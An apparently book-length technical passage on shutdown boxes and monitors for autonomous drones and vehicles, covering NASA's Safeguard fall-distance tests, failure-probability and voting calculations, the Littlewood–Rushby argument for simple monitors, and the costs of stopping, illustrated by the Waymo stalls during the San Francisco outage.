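The second test used an eight-rotor DJI S1000 and went as planned. The group used the Tarot's fall and two more rehearsals to predict where this drone would land, and stretched a net there. The drone completed its search pattern, flew towards the boundary, lost power and fell into the net. NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight* describes the drone as damaged but potentially repairable.

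### Calculating where the drone will land

Safeguard's terminate boundary is only as good as its estimate of the fall. The calculation starts with the drone's height h, its horizontal speed v and its upward speed u, which is negative if the drone is descending. The autopilot may be accelerating the drone at the moment of the cut, so the operator also enters a worst-case horizontal acceleration a and a vertical one b. Safeguard assumes that these act for 0.55 seconds, the time Geuther and colleagues give for one run of its program. The speeds at the start of the fall become

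v′ = v + 0.55a

u′ = u + 0.55b

Without air resistance, the time to reach the ground and the distance travelled are

t = (u′ + √(u′² + 2gh)) / g

d = v′·t

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The vertical boost points upwards because a drone that is still rising stays in the air longer and travels further.

For the DJI S1000, the height h was 28.5 metres, the horizontal speed v was 4.9 metres per second and the upward speed u was zero. With no added acceleration, it would fall for 2.41 seconds and travel 11.8 metres horizontally. The acceleration settings on the day were 4 metres per second squared horizontally and 2 vertically. These raise the horizontal speed to 7.1 metres per second and add an upward speed of 1.1, so the drone would fall for 2.53 seconds and travel 17.9 metres. It actually travelled about 15 metres.

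The same calculation for the Tarot X6 erred in the dangerous direction.

| | DJI S1000 | Tarot X6 |
|---|---|---|
| Height at power cut | 28.5 m | 39.2 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.9 m/s | 4.2 m/s |
| Vertical speed | 0 | 1.96 m/s downwards |
| Wind | 6 knots | 8 knots |
| Plain fall | 11.8 m | 11.1 m |
| Accelerations set (horizontal, vertical) | 4 and 2 m/s² | 2 and 2 m/s² |
| Distance with those settings | 17.9 m | 14.5 m |
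| Distance travelled | about 15 m | about 17.2 m |
| Error | about 3 m too long | about 2.7 m too short |

The operators had set the landing buffer to zero, but the Tarot still came down inside the boundary, probably because Safeguard also allows for position error and smoothed edges. Neither the PVS proofs nor the Class B process could have caught the mistake, because it was in a setting the operators entered.

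The plain calculation gives too short a distance for both drones, mainly because it ignores the effects of air. Air resistance lengthened the DJI's fall to about 3 seconds, so it had more time to move sideways. Air resistance would normally slow the sideways motion too, but the wind was blowing in nearly the same direction as the drone was moving. At its original speed of 4.9 metres per second, the drone would cover 14.7 metres in 3 seconds, which is very close to the measured distance.

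The formula also counts distance only from the moment the power is cut. If Safeguard takes 0.55 seconds to react, a drone flying at 4.9 metres per second travels another 2.7 metres before it begins to fall. A designer should add that distance unless another margin already covers it.

### From two falls to a safety margin

The group had tried to use the acceleration settings to allow for wind. After the tests, they looked for the values that would have matched each fall. The DJI needed 2 and 2, and the Tarot needed about 4 and 2, but each had flown with the other's values. Raising the horizontal setting after the Tarot's test had corrected that drone's error but produced the opposite error in the DJI's test.

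Geuther and colleagues concluded that the acceleration terms should cover only an unexpected surge at the moment of the cut, and that the landing buffer should account for wind. To size the buffer, they divided the extra distance each drone had travelled by the wind speed and adjusted the result to a fall from 30 metres. This gave 0.59 metres per knot for the Tarot and 0.54 for the DJI. At the average of 0.57, the competition's maximum wind of 15 knots adds 8.6 metres, which they rounded up to 10.

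The rule is based on only two falls, neither in more than 8 knots of wind, yet it assumes that the extra distance grows in proportion to the wind. The group therefore checked it with a drift-prediction tool from an earlier NASA flight programme. They fitted the tool to both falls, then varied the air resistance by 20% and the wind by 2 knots around the 15-knot maximum. The longest simulated fall was 22.5 metres, about 10 metres beyond the plain calculation and just enough to use up the buffer. The acceleration terms, now both set at 2, add another 3.4 metres of margin.

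With these settings, a drone at the competition's limits of 5 metres per second and 30 metres must stay at least 25.8 metres from the boundary, plus the allowances for position error and smoothed edges. At the stadium first chosen for the event, the flight area came within about 27 metres of the boundary, which left hardly any room for those allowances. The replacement site, a racetrack, had about 40 metres between the flight area and the boundary.

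These margins take up a lot of land. A square site with a 27-metre margin on every side must be 104 metres across to leave a flight area 50 metres across, so less than a quarter of its area is usable. Flying lower and slower reduces the margin. A parachute that worked at this height would also reduce it, though in wind it could carry the drone further.

The group planned more flights at various heights and speeds to validate the new settings, and recommended testing them with the racetrack's boundary. NASA postponed the competition.

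Safeguard's limit is easier to check than most because the box can measure the drone's position directly, and anyone with a map can see whether the drone was inside the polygon. A limit such as "stay away from people" would need software that recognises people. Safeguard enforces its simpler limit by cutting the power, which makes the drone fall. Both test drones reached about 16 or 17 metres per second as they fell. At 17 metres per second, a 4.5-kilogram drone hits with about the same energy as a 6-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 11 metres, so cutting the power is safe only if nobody is underneath.

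### Later use

By 2022, Langley's researchers were using Safeguard as one part of a larger system. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes how they connected it to a program that also received estimates of other risks, such as a weak battery or a nearby building, and chose a response such as hovering, returning or landing. Safeguard still ran on separate hardware and still calculated where the drone would fall. In these tests, however, its most serious warning triggered a recommendation to land rather than cutting the drone's power.

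For a flight in March 2022, the group deliberately placed a boundary close to the route. Safeguard issued its first warning and then its critical one, and the program correctly selected landing. The program did not send that decision to the autopilot, so the test did not cover the response.

A landing saves the drone, but it requires a working autopilot. Ancel and colleagues were also working to a less strict software class than Safeguard's for the program that chooses the response. The Tarot flight shows why the power cut is still needed as a last resort. The drone's autopilot was already trying to land while the wind carried it towards the boundary, so another command to land would not have helped.

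NASA has also offered Safeguard to industry, but in a licensing notice, NASA (2024) says that companies cannot license the software and must write or buy their own. NASA's Class B records and code tests apply to its own software, so a company building a Safeguard box would have to produce much of that evidence again.

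## Showing that the box will work when needed

A shutdown box can fail to stop the shuttle because its design is wrong or because a part has broken. A design mistake affects every copy of the box whenever the same situation arises, while a broken part affects only one box until someone notices. Engineers look for design mistakes by testing the box, proving properties of its design and deliberately introducing faults. To deal with broken parts, they estimate how often parts fail and check the box regularly. They have to do both, because a second copy of the box has the same design mistakes as the first, and parts can corrode even when the design has been proved correct.

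### Testing every case

A simple box might have six on/off inputs. Five are stop signals (the watchdog, emergency buttons, door switch, remote stop and low-voltage detector), and the sixth is the reset button. The box has four states: starting up, stopped, reset pressed and running. The inputs have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so there are 64 × 4 = 256 cases to test. For each one, a tester puts the box in the given state, applies the inputs, and checks that the relay and the next state are correct. An automated test covers all 256 cases in a few seconds.

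These 256 cases also cover every longer sequence of events. If the box starts in the right state and every step leads to the right next state, no series of steps can end in a wrong one. This holds only if the box has no memory beyond its state. A timer inside the box counts as memory, and one with 65,536 values would raise the total to 16.8 million cases. Testing them all would still take only 17 seconds at a million tests a second.

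The relay should close in only three of the 256 cases, all with no stop signal active. In one, the operator releases the reset button after pressing it. In the other two, the box is already running, with the button either up or down. A reviewer can therefore focus on these three cases and check that the relay is open in the other 253.

Exhaustive testing checks the box against a table of expected responses, but the table may be wrong. Suppose the reset button jams down while the shuttle is running, and the box trips. Once the stop signals clear, the box detects a pressed button and moves to its "reset pressed" state. When a technician frees the button an hour later, the box treats this as a release and closes the relay. The box passed all 256 tests because the table didn't require the button to be up before a press counts. Adding a fifth state that waits for the button to come up fixes the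 mistake and raises the number of tests to 320.

Testing every possible input is impractical when the inputs are precise numbers. If a box compares speed with distance, and each is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, pairs to test. At a million tests a second, that would take about 585,000 years. The designer can often avoid this by rounding the inputs. Speeds up to 10 metres per second and distances up to 50 metres, both in steps of 0.1, give only 50,601 pairs. Rounding each speed up and each distance down keeps the error on the safe side.

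For larger programs, testers can usually run only a sample of the possible tests, chosen to exercise all the code. NASA's *HR-39*, guidance on autonomous functions in crewed spacecraft, calls for a strict version of this known as modified condition/decision coverage. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule that trips on any of five stop signals, this takes six tests instead of 32: one with every signal off, and one with each signal on alone. These six would miss a fault that appears only when two signals are on together.

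### What a proof adds and what it leaves out

A proof can cover all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs because it analyses the calculation instead of running it. Suppose the box works out the braking distance by squaring the speed in millimetres per second and storing the result as a 32-bit number. The largest value it can store is 4,294,967,295, and anything larger wraps round to start again from zero. If a broken sensor reports 65,537 millimetres per second (236 kilometres per hour), the square wraps round to 131,073. At a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the box calculates a braking distance of less than 2 centimetres, although stopping from the reported speed would take 537 metres.

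Tests at ordinary shuttle speeds would never reveal this. Anyone trying to prove that the calculated distance is never too short would be unable to finish the proof because of it, and would add a check that rejects impossible speeds.

The proof still doesn't cover the speed sensor, the wire that carries the trip signal, or the relay and brakes at the other end. NASA's proofs for Safeguard, for example, depended on the drone's measured position being correct. A designer can partly address this by stating the assumption in the proof, for instance that the speed reading is never more than 0.2 metres per second too low. Testers can then check that figure on the real sensor.

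A proof also cannot correct a wrong specification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a fault in the aircraft's data network. The aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the network, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded.

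### Breaking the box on purpose

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a fault and checks the response. This can expose problems in wiring and hardware that a proof of the code does not cover. A test plan for the shuttle's box might include these faults:

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Freeze the planner | Trip within the timeout |
| Send refreshes at twice the normal rate | Trip, if the watchdog has a window |
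| Cut any wire in the stop loop | Trip |
| Short the wires of an emergency button | Trip, or refuse the next start |
| Hold relay K1 closed to imitate a weld | K2 still stops the shuttle, and the next start fails |
| Lower the supply voltage slowly | Trip before the processor becomes unreliable |
| Flip a bit in the box's memory | Trip, or continue with correct outputs |

A tester who imitates the weld by clipping a wire across K1's power contacts will get a misleading result. K1 still moves freely, so its linked contact indicates no fault.

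With 30 possible faults, there are 30 single-fault tests but 435 tests for pairs of faults. Testers can test fewer pairs by concentrating on faults that may stay hidden, since a hidden fault is likely to still be present when another occurs.

Fault injection can also show where a monitor should check the main controller. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, flipped bits in processors running Autoware, an open-source driving program, and measured how often an error in one part changed the final output. Errors in three programs near the end of the chain, which turn a planned path into commands, changed the output 20%, 71% and 80% of the time. A flipped bit in a steering command may turn the wheels. Errors in perception programs had much less effect, because one flipped bit among millions of laser points usually makes little difference.

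A monitor should therefore check the commands after the last program has handled them. Wan and colleagues injected brief hardware errors, not the misclassifications that worry designers most, so their experiment does not show that perception is the safer part overall. Fault injection also does not measure how often faults occur, so designers need failure rates as well.

### Hidden failures and the time between tests

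A welded relay can go unnoticed until the shuttle needs to stop. Course notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe two ways to find such failures: diagnostic tests, which run automatically while the system operates, and proof tests, which are full checks at regular intervals. A dangerous undetected failure prevents the stop and is missed by the automatic diagnostics, so it stays hidden until the next proof test or the next time the stop is needed.

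Let λ be the rate of these failures and T the proof-test interval. The chance that a channel (a complete path from sensor to relay) has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next. Its average over the interval is the probability of failure on demand:

PFD = λT / 2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ an hour (one failure in 114 years) and a test every 8,760 hours (one year), the result is 0.0044. The channel therefore misses about 0.44% of demands, equivalent to being out of order for 38 hours a year.

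Testing every day instead of every year reduces the figure to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but only for failures that the daily test can find. The *PDS method*, which Lundteigen (2007) describes for the oil and gas industry, counts separately the failures that testing cannot reveal. A morning test in the depot can show that the shuttle's brakes close, but not that worn linings will stop a full vehicle on a wet descent. If the daily test finds 90% of failures and a yearly inspection finds the rest, the channel misses 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, nearly all because of the remaining 10%.

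Nobody can check λ by watching one machine. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, calculate that a component with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour will pass about 56 yearly tests before it fails one. With 25 such components, a test finds a failure about every two years. A small operator therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's figures, while the owner of a large fleet can compare them with its own records.

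### Two channels and what they share

If either of two channels can stop the shuttle, both must fail before it misses a trip. Squaring 0.0044 gives 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, but this is slightly too low. When someone tests both channels on the same day, both are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the next test. Averaging the product over the whole interval gives

PFD = (λT)² / 3 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

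Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, expresses the same correction as four-thirds of the single-channel figure squared.

On paper, the second channel makes the box 170 times better. But the pair is still exposed to common-cause failures, such as water in a shared connector or a technician fitting the same wrong part twice. The usual model makes these a fraction β of each channel's failures and treats them as failures of one extra part that both channels need:

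PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

With β = 5%, independent failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and common-cause failures 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The pair is now only 18 times better than one channel, and a third channel would hardly help.

Even a β of 5% may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and suggested values from 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other equipment, where an earlier handbook had 5% to 7%. With the higher values, the pair would miss between 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. The six installations differed widely from one another, and valves in salt air may not fail the way relays in a shuttle do. But the higher values come from real failures, whereas much of the earlier data came from expert judgement and the nuclear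 industry.

Testing the channels at different times helps with both kinds of failure. If the operator tests one in January and the other in July, and immediately checks the other channel whenever one fails, a common fault stays hidden for half as long. With β = 5%, this cuts the total to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ without new hardware. Physically separating the channels reduces β.

Repairs can cancel the benefit of a second channel. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels that is switched off for a month after any failure while the equipment it protects keeps running. This adds 1.46 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure on demand, over 50 times the 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ from hidden failures. The shuttle's operator can avoid this added risk by parking the vehicle until the repair is finished. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the fuller formulas from IEC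 61508, which include repair times and a separate common-cause fraction for failures that diagnostics detect.

### False trips and voting

A channel can also fail by tripping for no reason. If each channel does this at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, one channel trips falsely 0.088 times a year, or once in 11 years. A pair in which either channel can stop the shuttle trips falsely twice as often, about 0.18 times a year. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add another cause, false demands, in which working sensors misread the scene, as when a flame detector reacts to reflected sunlight. A driverless vehicle outdoors may have more false demands than internal failures.

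Designers can reduce false trips with two-out-of-three voting, in which the machine stops only if at least two of three channels signal a stop. One faulty channel then cannot cause or prevent a stop on its own. The table compares the arrangements, assuming that 5% of failures of each kind come from causes shared between channels, that proof tests are done yearly, and that a channel that has signalled a false stop takes a day to repair.

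| Arrangement | Demands missed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.088 |
| Two channels, either can trip | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.17 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.0044 |
| Two out of three | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0045 |

Requiring two channels to agree nearly eliminates false trips but misses almost twice as many demands as a single channel, since a failure in either one prevents the stop. Two-out-of-three voting has about 38 times fewer false trips than a pair in which either channel can trip. It misses slightly more demands, because any of its three pairs of channels could fail together.

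Voting needs a third channel and a way to count the votes. Three relays with two contacts each can count them without software. The contacts are wired as three parallel branches, each with contacts from a different pair of relays in series, so current flows as long as any two relays stay closed. If a program counts the votes instead, all three channels share it, and its failures belong in the common-cause term.

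### Relating the figures to safety levels

IEC 61508 groups these figures into four safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849-1 uses five performance levels, from a to e.

| IEC 61508 | Demands missed | Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
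| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – |

If demands occur less than once a year, the single channel falls in the SIL 2 range. The pair would reach SIL 4 if all failures were independent, but the 5% that have a common cause bring it down to SIL 3.

Most vehicles need their box more often than that, and the hourly rate is then the right measure. *Calculation of PFH*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, covers this measure. Suppose the shuttle's planner freezes once a month. After the first missed trip, someone will notice that the box is broken, so each hidden failure can cause only one. The box therefore misses at most 0.0088 trips a year, which is its failure rate. Multiplying 12 demands by 0.0044 gives 0.053, which is too high because it counts repeated misses from the same failure. At 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, the single channel now just falls short of SIL 2, while the pair, at about 6 × 10⁻⁸,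 stays in SIL 3.

According to Phoenix Contact, which makes industrial electronics, a performance level depends on the structure of the circuit, the share of failures that diagnostics detect, and a points score for measures against failures with a common cause, as well as on the failure rate. *Functional safety of machine controls*, by Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, provides worked example circuits for every level, which are a good starting point for a first design. Failure rates for relays do not cover software mistakes, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for how engineers develop and check the software.

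### Why multiplying two failure probabilities is wrong

Suppose the main controller and a complex monitor each mishandle one dangerous situation in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby explain why it is usually wrong to multiply the two figures and conclude that both fail together only once in a million, even if separate teams built the two systems.

If the main controller has just failed, the situation is probably a hard one, so the monitor is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose one demand in 100 is hard, such as a pedestrian in falling snow at dusk. If the controller and the monitor each fail on 10% of the hard demands and never on the rest, each fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Multiplying those two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. But both actually fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often.

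In general, the probability that both fail is

pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two overall failure probabilities, and θA and θB are the chances that each system fails on a particular kind of demand. The covariance term measures how far the same demands are hard for both. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, about a hundred times the product. Designers of a real system rarely know it. Littlewood and Rushby accept that a second, different system usually helps, but nobody can say by how much.

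### Multiplying by the chance that the monitor is imperfect

The solution came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design mistakes.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail through a design mistake, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and let qB be the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

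1. The pair can miss a demand only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect channel: it fails every time the complex one does.
3. Whether the simple channel is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. It does not change from one demand to the next, so a failure of the complex channel on a hard demand does not make imperfection any more likely.

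The probability of a missed demand is therefore at most pA × qB. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the limit is one in 100,000.

This result strongly favours simple monitors. With a simple monitor that has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the designer can claim a failure probability for the pair a hundred times lower than with a complex monitor that fails on one demand in 1,000. The complex monitor is almost certainly imperfect, so qB is close to 1 and multiplying by it barely reduces the failure probability. Without knowing the covariance, the designer can claim only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better member, which fails on one demand in 1,000.

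The argument also applies to a monitor that checks a continuously running controller. If the controller acts dangerously at a rate fA, dangerous actions get past the monitor at a rate of at most fA × qB plus the failure rate of anything the two share, such as a sensor.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can measure qB. It expresses a degree of belief based on proofs, reviews and tests, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that assessors have no experience of estimating it. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for well-checked software, and use the most cautious, 10⁻², in their example. Under their rule, if the final tests reveal a single failure, the claim of perfection is lost and the developers must replace the whole channel. Testers can, however, measure pA directly. By the same formula as for failure-free miles, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure support a pA of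 at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If the complex channel fails in testing, perhaps the developers misunderstood the requirements, and the simple channel may have the same flaw. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a shared mistake defeats both, so that the limit becomes

C + pA × qB

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which doubles the result in the example to 2 × 10⁻⁵. After that, improving either channel hardly helps, just as adding relays hardly helps once common causes dominate. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) developed an alternative that does not assume the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are independent. It multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that qB is below 10⁻⁴, they can be 85% sure that the pair misses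 fewer than one demand in 100 million.

Perfection may also seem too strict a requirement. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax it to "quasi-perfect", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference over the system's life.

A more serious problem for autonomous vehicles is that a monitor that works perfectly may still check the wrong property. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying to London lost engine power because the tanks feeding its engines had run low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate unit detected the low level, but the warning computer was designed to ignore that signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think that a monitor of how the fuel was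 distributed would have raised the alarm much earlier. They recommend choosing the properties to monitor from the safety case instead of the software's detailed requirements, which may contain the mistake that the monitor should catch.

A property can also match the danger in most situations but not all. Suppose a shuttle's monitor checks a property that covers 90% of the controller's dangerous failures, and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect within that 90%. The share of dangerous failures that gets through is then up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. The monitor reduces the danger about ninefold, compared with a hundredfold if the property covered every dangerous failure, and further proof of its code would barely change this. A property that covers more failures would help more, provided that the monitor stays simple enough to check.

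Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures because they consider them small and well understood. That is reasonable for a nuclear plant but not for a cheap box. In a single channel tested yearly, hardware failures add 0.44 percentage points to the 1% chance of a design mistake, so they account for almost a third of the total. Daily tests would remove most of that contribution.

An average can also hide how risk is spread across a fleet. Every shuttle runs the same monitor software, so a 1% chance of imperfection means a 1% chance that all the monitors share the same flaw, not that one shuttle in 100 has a faulty monitor. The average is still useful for comparing designs, but an operator should plan for the bad case by introducing new monitor software on a few vehicles before the rest.

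Finally, a monitor that never misses a demand may still trip too often. Littlewood and Rushby calculate false trips separately because the monitor alone causes them, so a more reliable main controller doesn't reduce them. They conclude that either the monitor needs a much stronger claim of perfection against false trips, such as a one-in-a-million chance of imperfection, or an unnecessary stop must do little harm. Long tests without a false trip can ease the first requirement. Whether a vehicle can meet the second depends on where it stops and who is behind it.

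## What stopping costs

Stopping has drawbacks even when the shutdown box works perfectly. If the campus shuttle's planner freezes and the box applies the brakes, the passengers are safe but late, and somebody has to go out and restart the vehicle. Whenever the box trips, correctly or not, the system abandons its task. A false trip causes the delay without preventing any harm, and people begin to distrust the box. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when a car brakes on a motorway and the lorry behind runs into it.

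Each of these three problems has its own remedy. A quicker restart reduces the loss from an abandoned task, better sensors and limits prevent unnecessary stops, and a better place to stop reduces the harm a stop causes. A designer who treats them as one problem may spend money on the wrong remedy. A more accurate sensor, for instance, doesn't help an ambulance stuck behind a car that had a good reason to stop.

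### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that continuing leads to harm, H the size of that harm and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

p > C / H

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a harmless stop, the shuttle should stop whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If stopping would block a live traffic lane and be 20 times as bad as a harmless stop, the threshold rises to 20/1,000, or 2%. With the same fault and a 1% probability of harm, the shuttle should therefore stop on a quiet campus road but keep going in the traffic lane.

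This version of the rule assumes that stopping always prevents the harm and never causes any of its own. Let e be the share of the harm that a stop prevents, and q the probability that the stop causes an equally serious accident. If C now covers only the delay, the threshold becomes

p > (C/H + q) / e

The threshold is 0.75% when the harmless-stop ratio is 0.1%, there is a 0.5% chance that another vehicle hits the stopped one, and stopping prevents 80% of the harm. Most of the threshold comes from the risk of being hit, so stopping out of traffic would lower it far more than restarting faster.

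The designer of a simple box estimates p before the shuttle runs and turns the estimate into a fixed limit, such as a timeout or a minimum distance. The estimates are rough, and the ratio of H to C is partly a value judgement. Someone who thinks a death is a million times as bad as a five-minute delay will want a threshold of one in a million rather than one in a thousand. The rule also counts harm to everyone, but the people who decide often bear only part of it. For example, the operator loses money when the shuttle stops but isn't the one injured when it fails to stop for a pedestrian.

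### Twenty false trips for every real one

Suppose the shuttle has one dangerous fault every 10,000 hours, and its box makes one false trip every 500 hours. In 10,000 hours, the box will make 20 false trips and, if it catches the fault, one real one. Only 1 in 21 trips, or 4.8%, is real. Even if the box is very accurate at any given moment, most of its trips can be false, because dangerous faults are rare and there are so many fault-free hours in which a false trip can happen.

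A box with that ratio can still be worthwhile. If every real fault would have caused harm, the probability of harm at each trip is 4.8%, which is above both thresholds in the simple version of the rule. The 21 stops do 21 units of harm on the campus road, or 420 if each blocks a traffic lane, while the box prevents 1,000. If only one real fault in four would have caused harm, the probability falls to 1.2%, and the box is worthwhile on the campus road but not in the traffic lane.

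The same arithmetic can help choose a limit. The table compares three settings of one monitor over 10,000 hours. In that time there is one real fault, which would cause 1,000 units of harm if the monitor missed it. The false-trip and detection figures are invented, but real monitors show the same pattern.

| Setting | False trips | Chance of catching the fault | Total cost, harmless stops | Total cost, lane-blocking stops |
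|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 99% | 111 | 2,030 |
| Medium | 20 | 95% | 71 | 469 |
| Loose | 2 | 80% | 203 | 256 |
| No monitor | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The medium monitor setting is best where stopping is harmless, and the loose setting is best where a stopped vehicle blocks a lane. In that second case, the strict setting costs twice as much as having no monitor, even though it misses the fewest faults. A vehicle that uses both kinds of road may need two settings, or a route that avoids one kind.

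Improving the main controller raises the ratio of false trips to real ones. If better software cuts dangerous faults to one in 100,000 hours and the box stays the same, there will be 200 false trips for each real one. The machine is safer overall, but the box looks more like a nuisance, so its false trips need to become rarer as the controller improves.

### Why operators bypass the box

An attendant who works with the shuttle for 2,000 hours a year will see about four false trips a year and a real one about every five years. The chance of having no real fault in the first year is 82%, so most new attendants will spend that year seeing the box stop the shuttle only when nothing is wrong.

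Even necessary stops may not persuade them, because a successful stop prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed. For example, when Safeguard cut the power to the drifting Tarot drone, nobody could tell whether the pilot would have regained control a few seconds later. But everyone aboard notices the delay a stop causes, and it may count against the attendant.

A shutdown box is usually easy to bypass. Someone can run a wire across a contact in the stop loop, lengthen the timeout, or leave a test switch in the wrong position after a repair. Bypassing it may also be sensible for that person, since they save time on every trip and will probably never have the accident that the box would have prevented.

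Bypassing the box can affect safety more than any component does. The pair of channels in the previous section missed 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of demands. If people bypass the box for just 1% of the shuttle's working hours and faults are equally likely at all times, it misses about 1.02% of demands, or 43 times as many. A third relay would not prevent these added misses. The true figure may be higher, because people are most tempted to bypass a box when it trips often, as it might in heavy snow, and the planner may also perform poorly in those conditions.

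The best remedy is to reduce the false trips. The box should record the readings that caused each trip, and someone should review them and compare the false-trip rate with the figure the designer assumed. Providing a limited bypass also gives people less reason to improvise one. For the shuttle in the first example, the bypass might require a key, disable only one sensor, expire after ten minutes and limit speed to 1 metre per second. At that speed, the shuttle would stop in half a metre once its watchdog timed out, and an attendant walking beside it could reach the emergency button.

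### Robotaxis that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that the planned move is safe. During a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

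The main controllers in these cars were still running and had stopped the cars by default while they waited for a person to confirm; no shutdown box had cut the power. The request for confirmation worked rather like a watchdog in reverse, because the car stayed where it was until someone replied. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually handle a dark junction, but Waymo doesn't say how many cars waited or for how long, so nobody can use the figure to calculate how often they got stuck.

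The queue for remote help can grow quickly when one event affects every car, even if the remote team has plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day. Suppose the team can answer 300 requests an hour and normally receives 50. If an outage raises the number to 400, the queue grows by 100 an hour. After three hours, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait an hour.

Simultaneous stops also cause more disruption than the same number spread over a year. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first. This is hard for a company whose remote workers handle each car separately. In the stopping rule, C depends on how many other machines have stopped nearby, and a designer who measured it one car at a time would set the threshold too low for a city-wide failure.

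Waymo said it would give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a remote worker's check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the worker's answer altered what the car did, which Waymo does not report. A car could instead ask for confirmation before it reaches the junction and pull over if no answer comes within a fixed time. This would reduce the disruption from unanswered requests while keeping the check.

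A single stopped car can do harm in an emergency. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance and other emergency vehicles after a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin, Texas. Whether or not the delay affected anyone's injuries, a stop that would have caused a few minutes' delay on another evening could have led to a death there.

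California has responded by limiting how long such a stop can last. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, the state's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and to clear their vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave. Two minutes is too short to send a driver across the city, so either the car must still be able to move itself or someone at the scene must be able to move it. That is difficult if a shutdown box has locked the brakes and will accept only a reset at the vehicle. Operators of vehicles with such a box therefore need to give emergency crews a safe way to release the brakes and push the vehicle aside.

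### Robotaxis that did not stop, or did not stay stopped

Waymo has had more trouble with regulators for failing to stop than for stopping unnecessarily. In October 2025, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car "failed to stop and remain stopped" for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. American drivers must wait for a bus showing these signals because children may be crossing.

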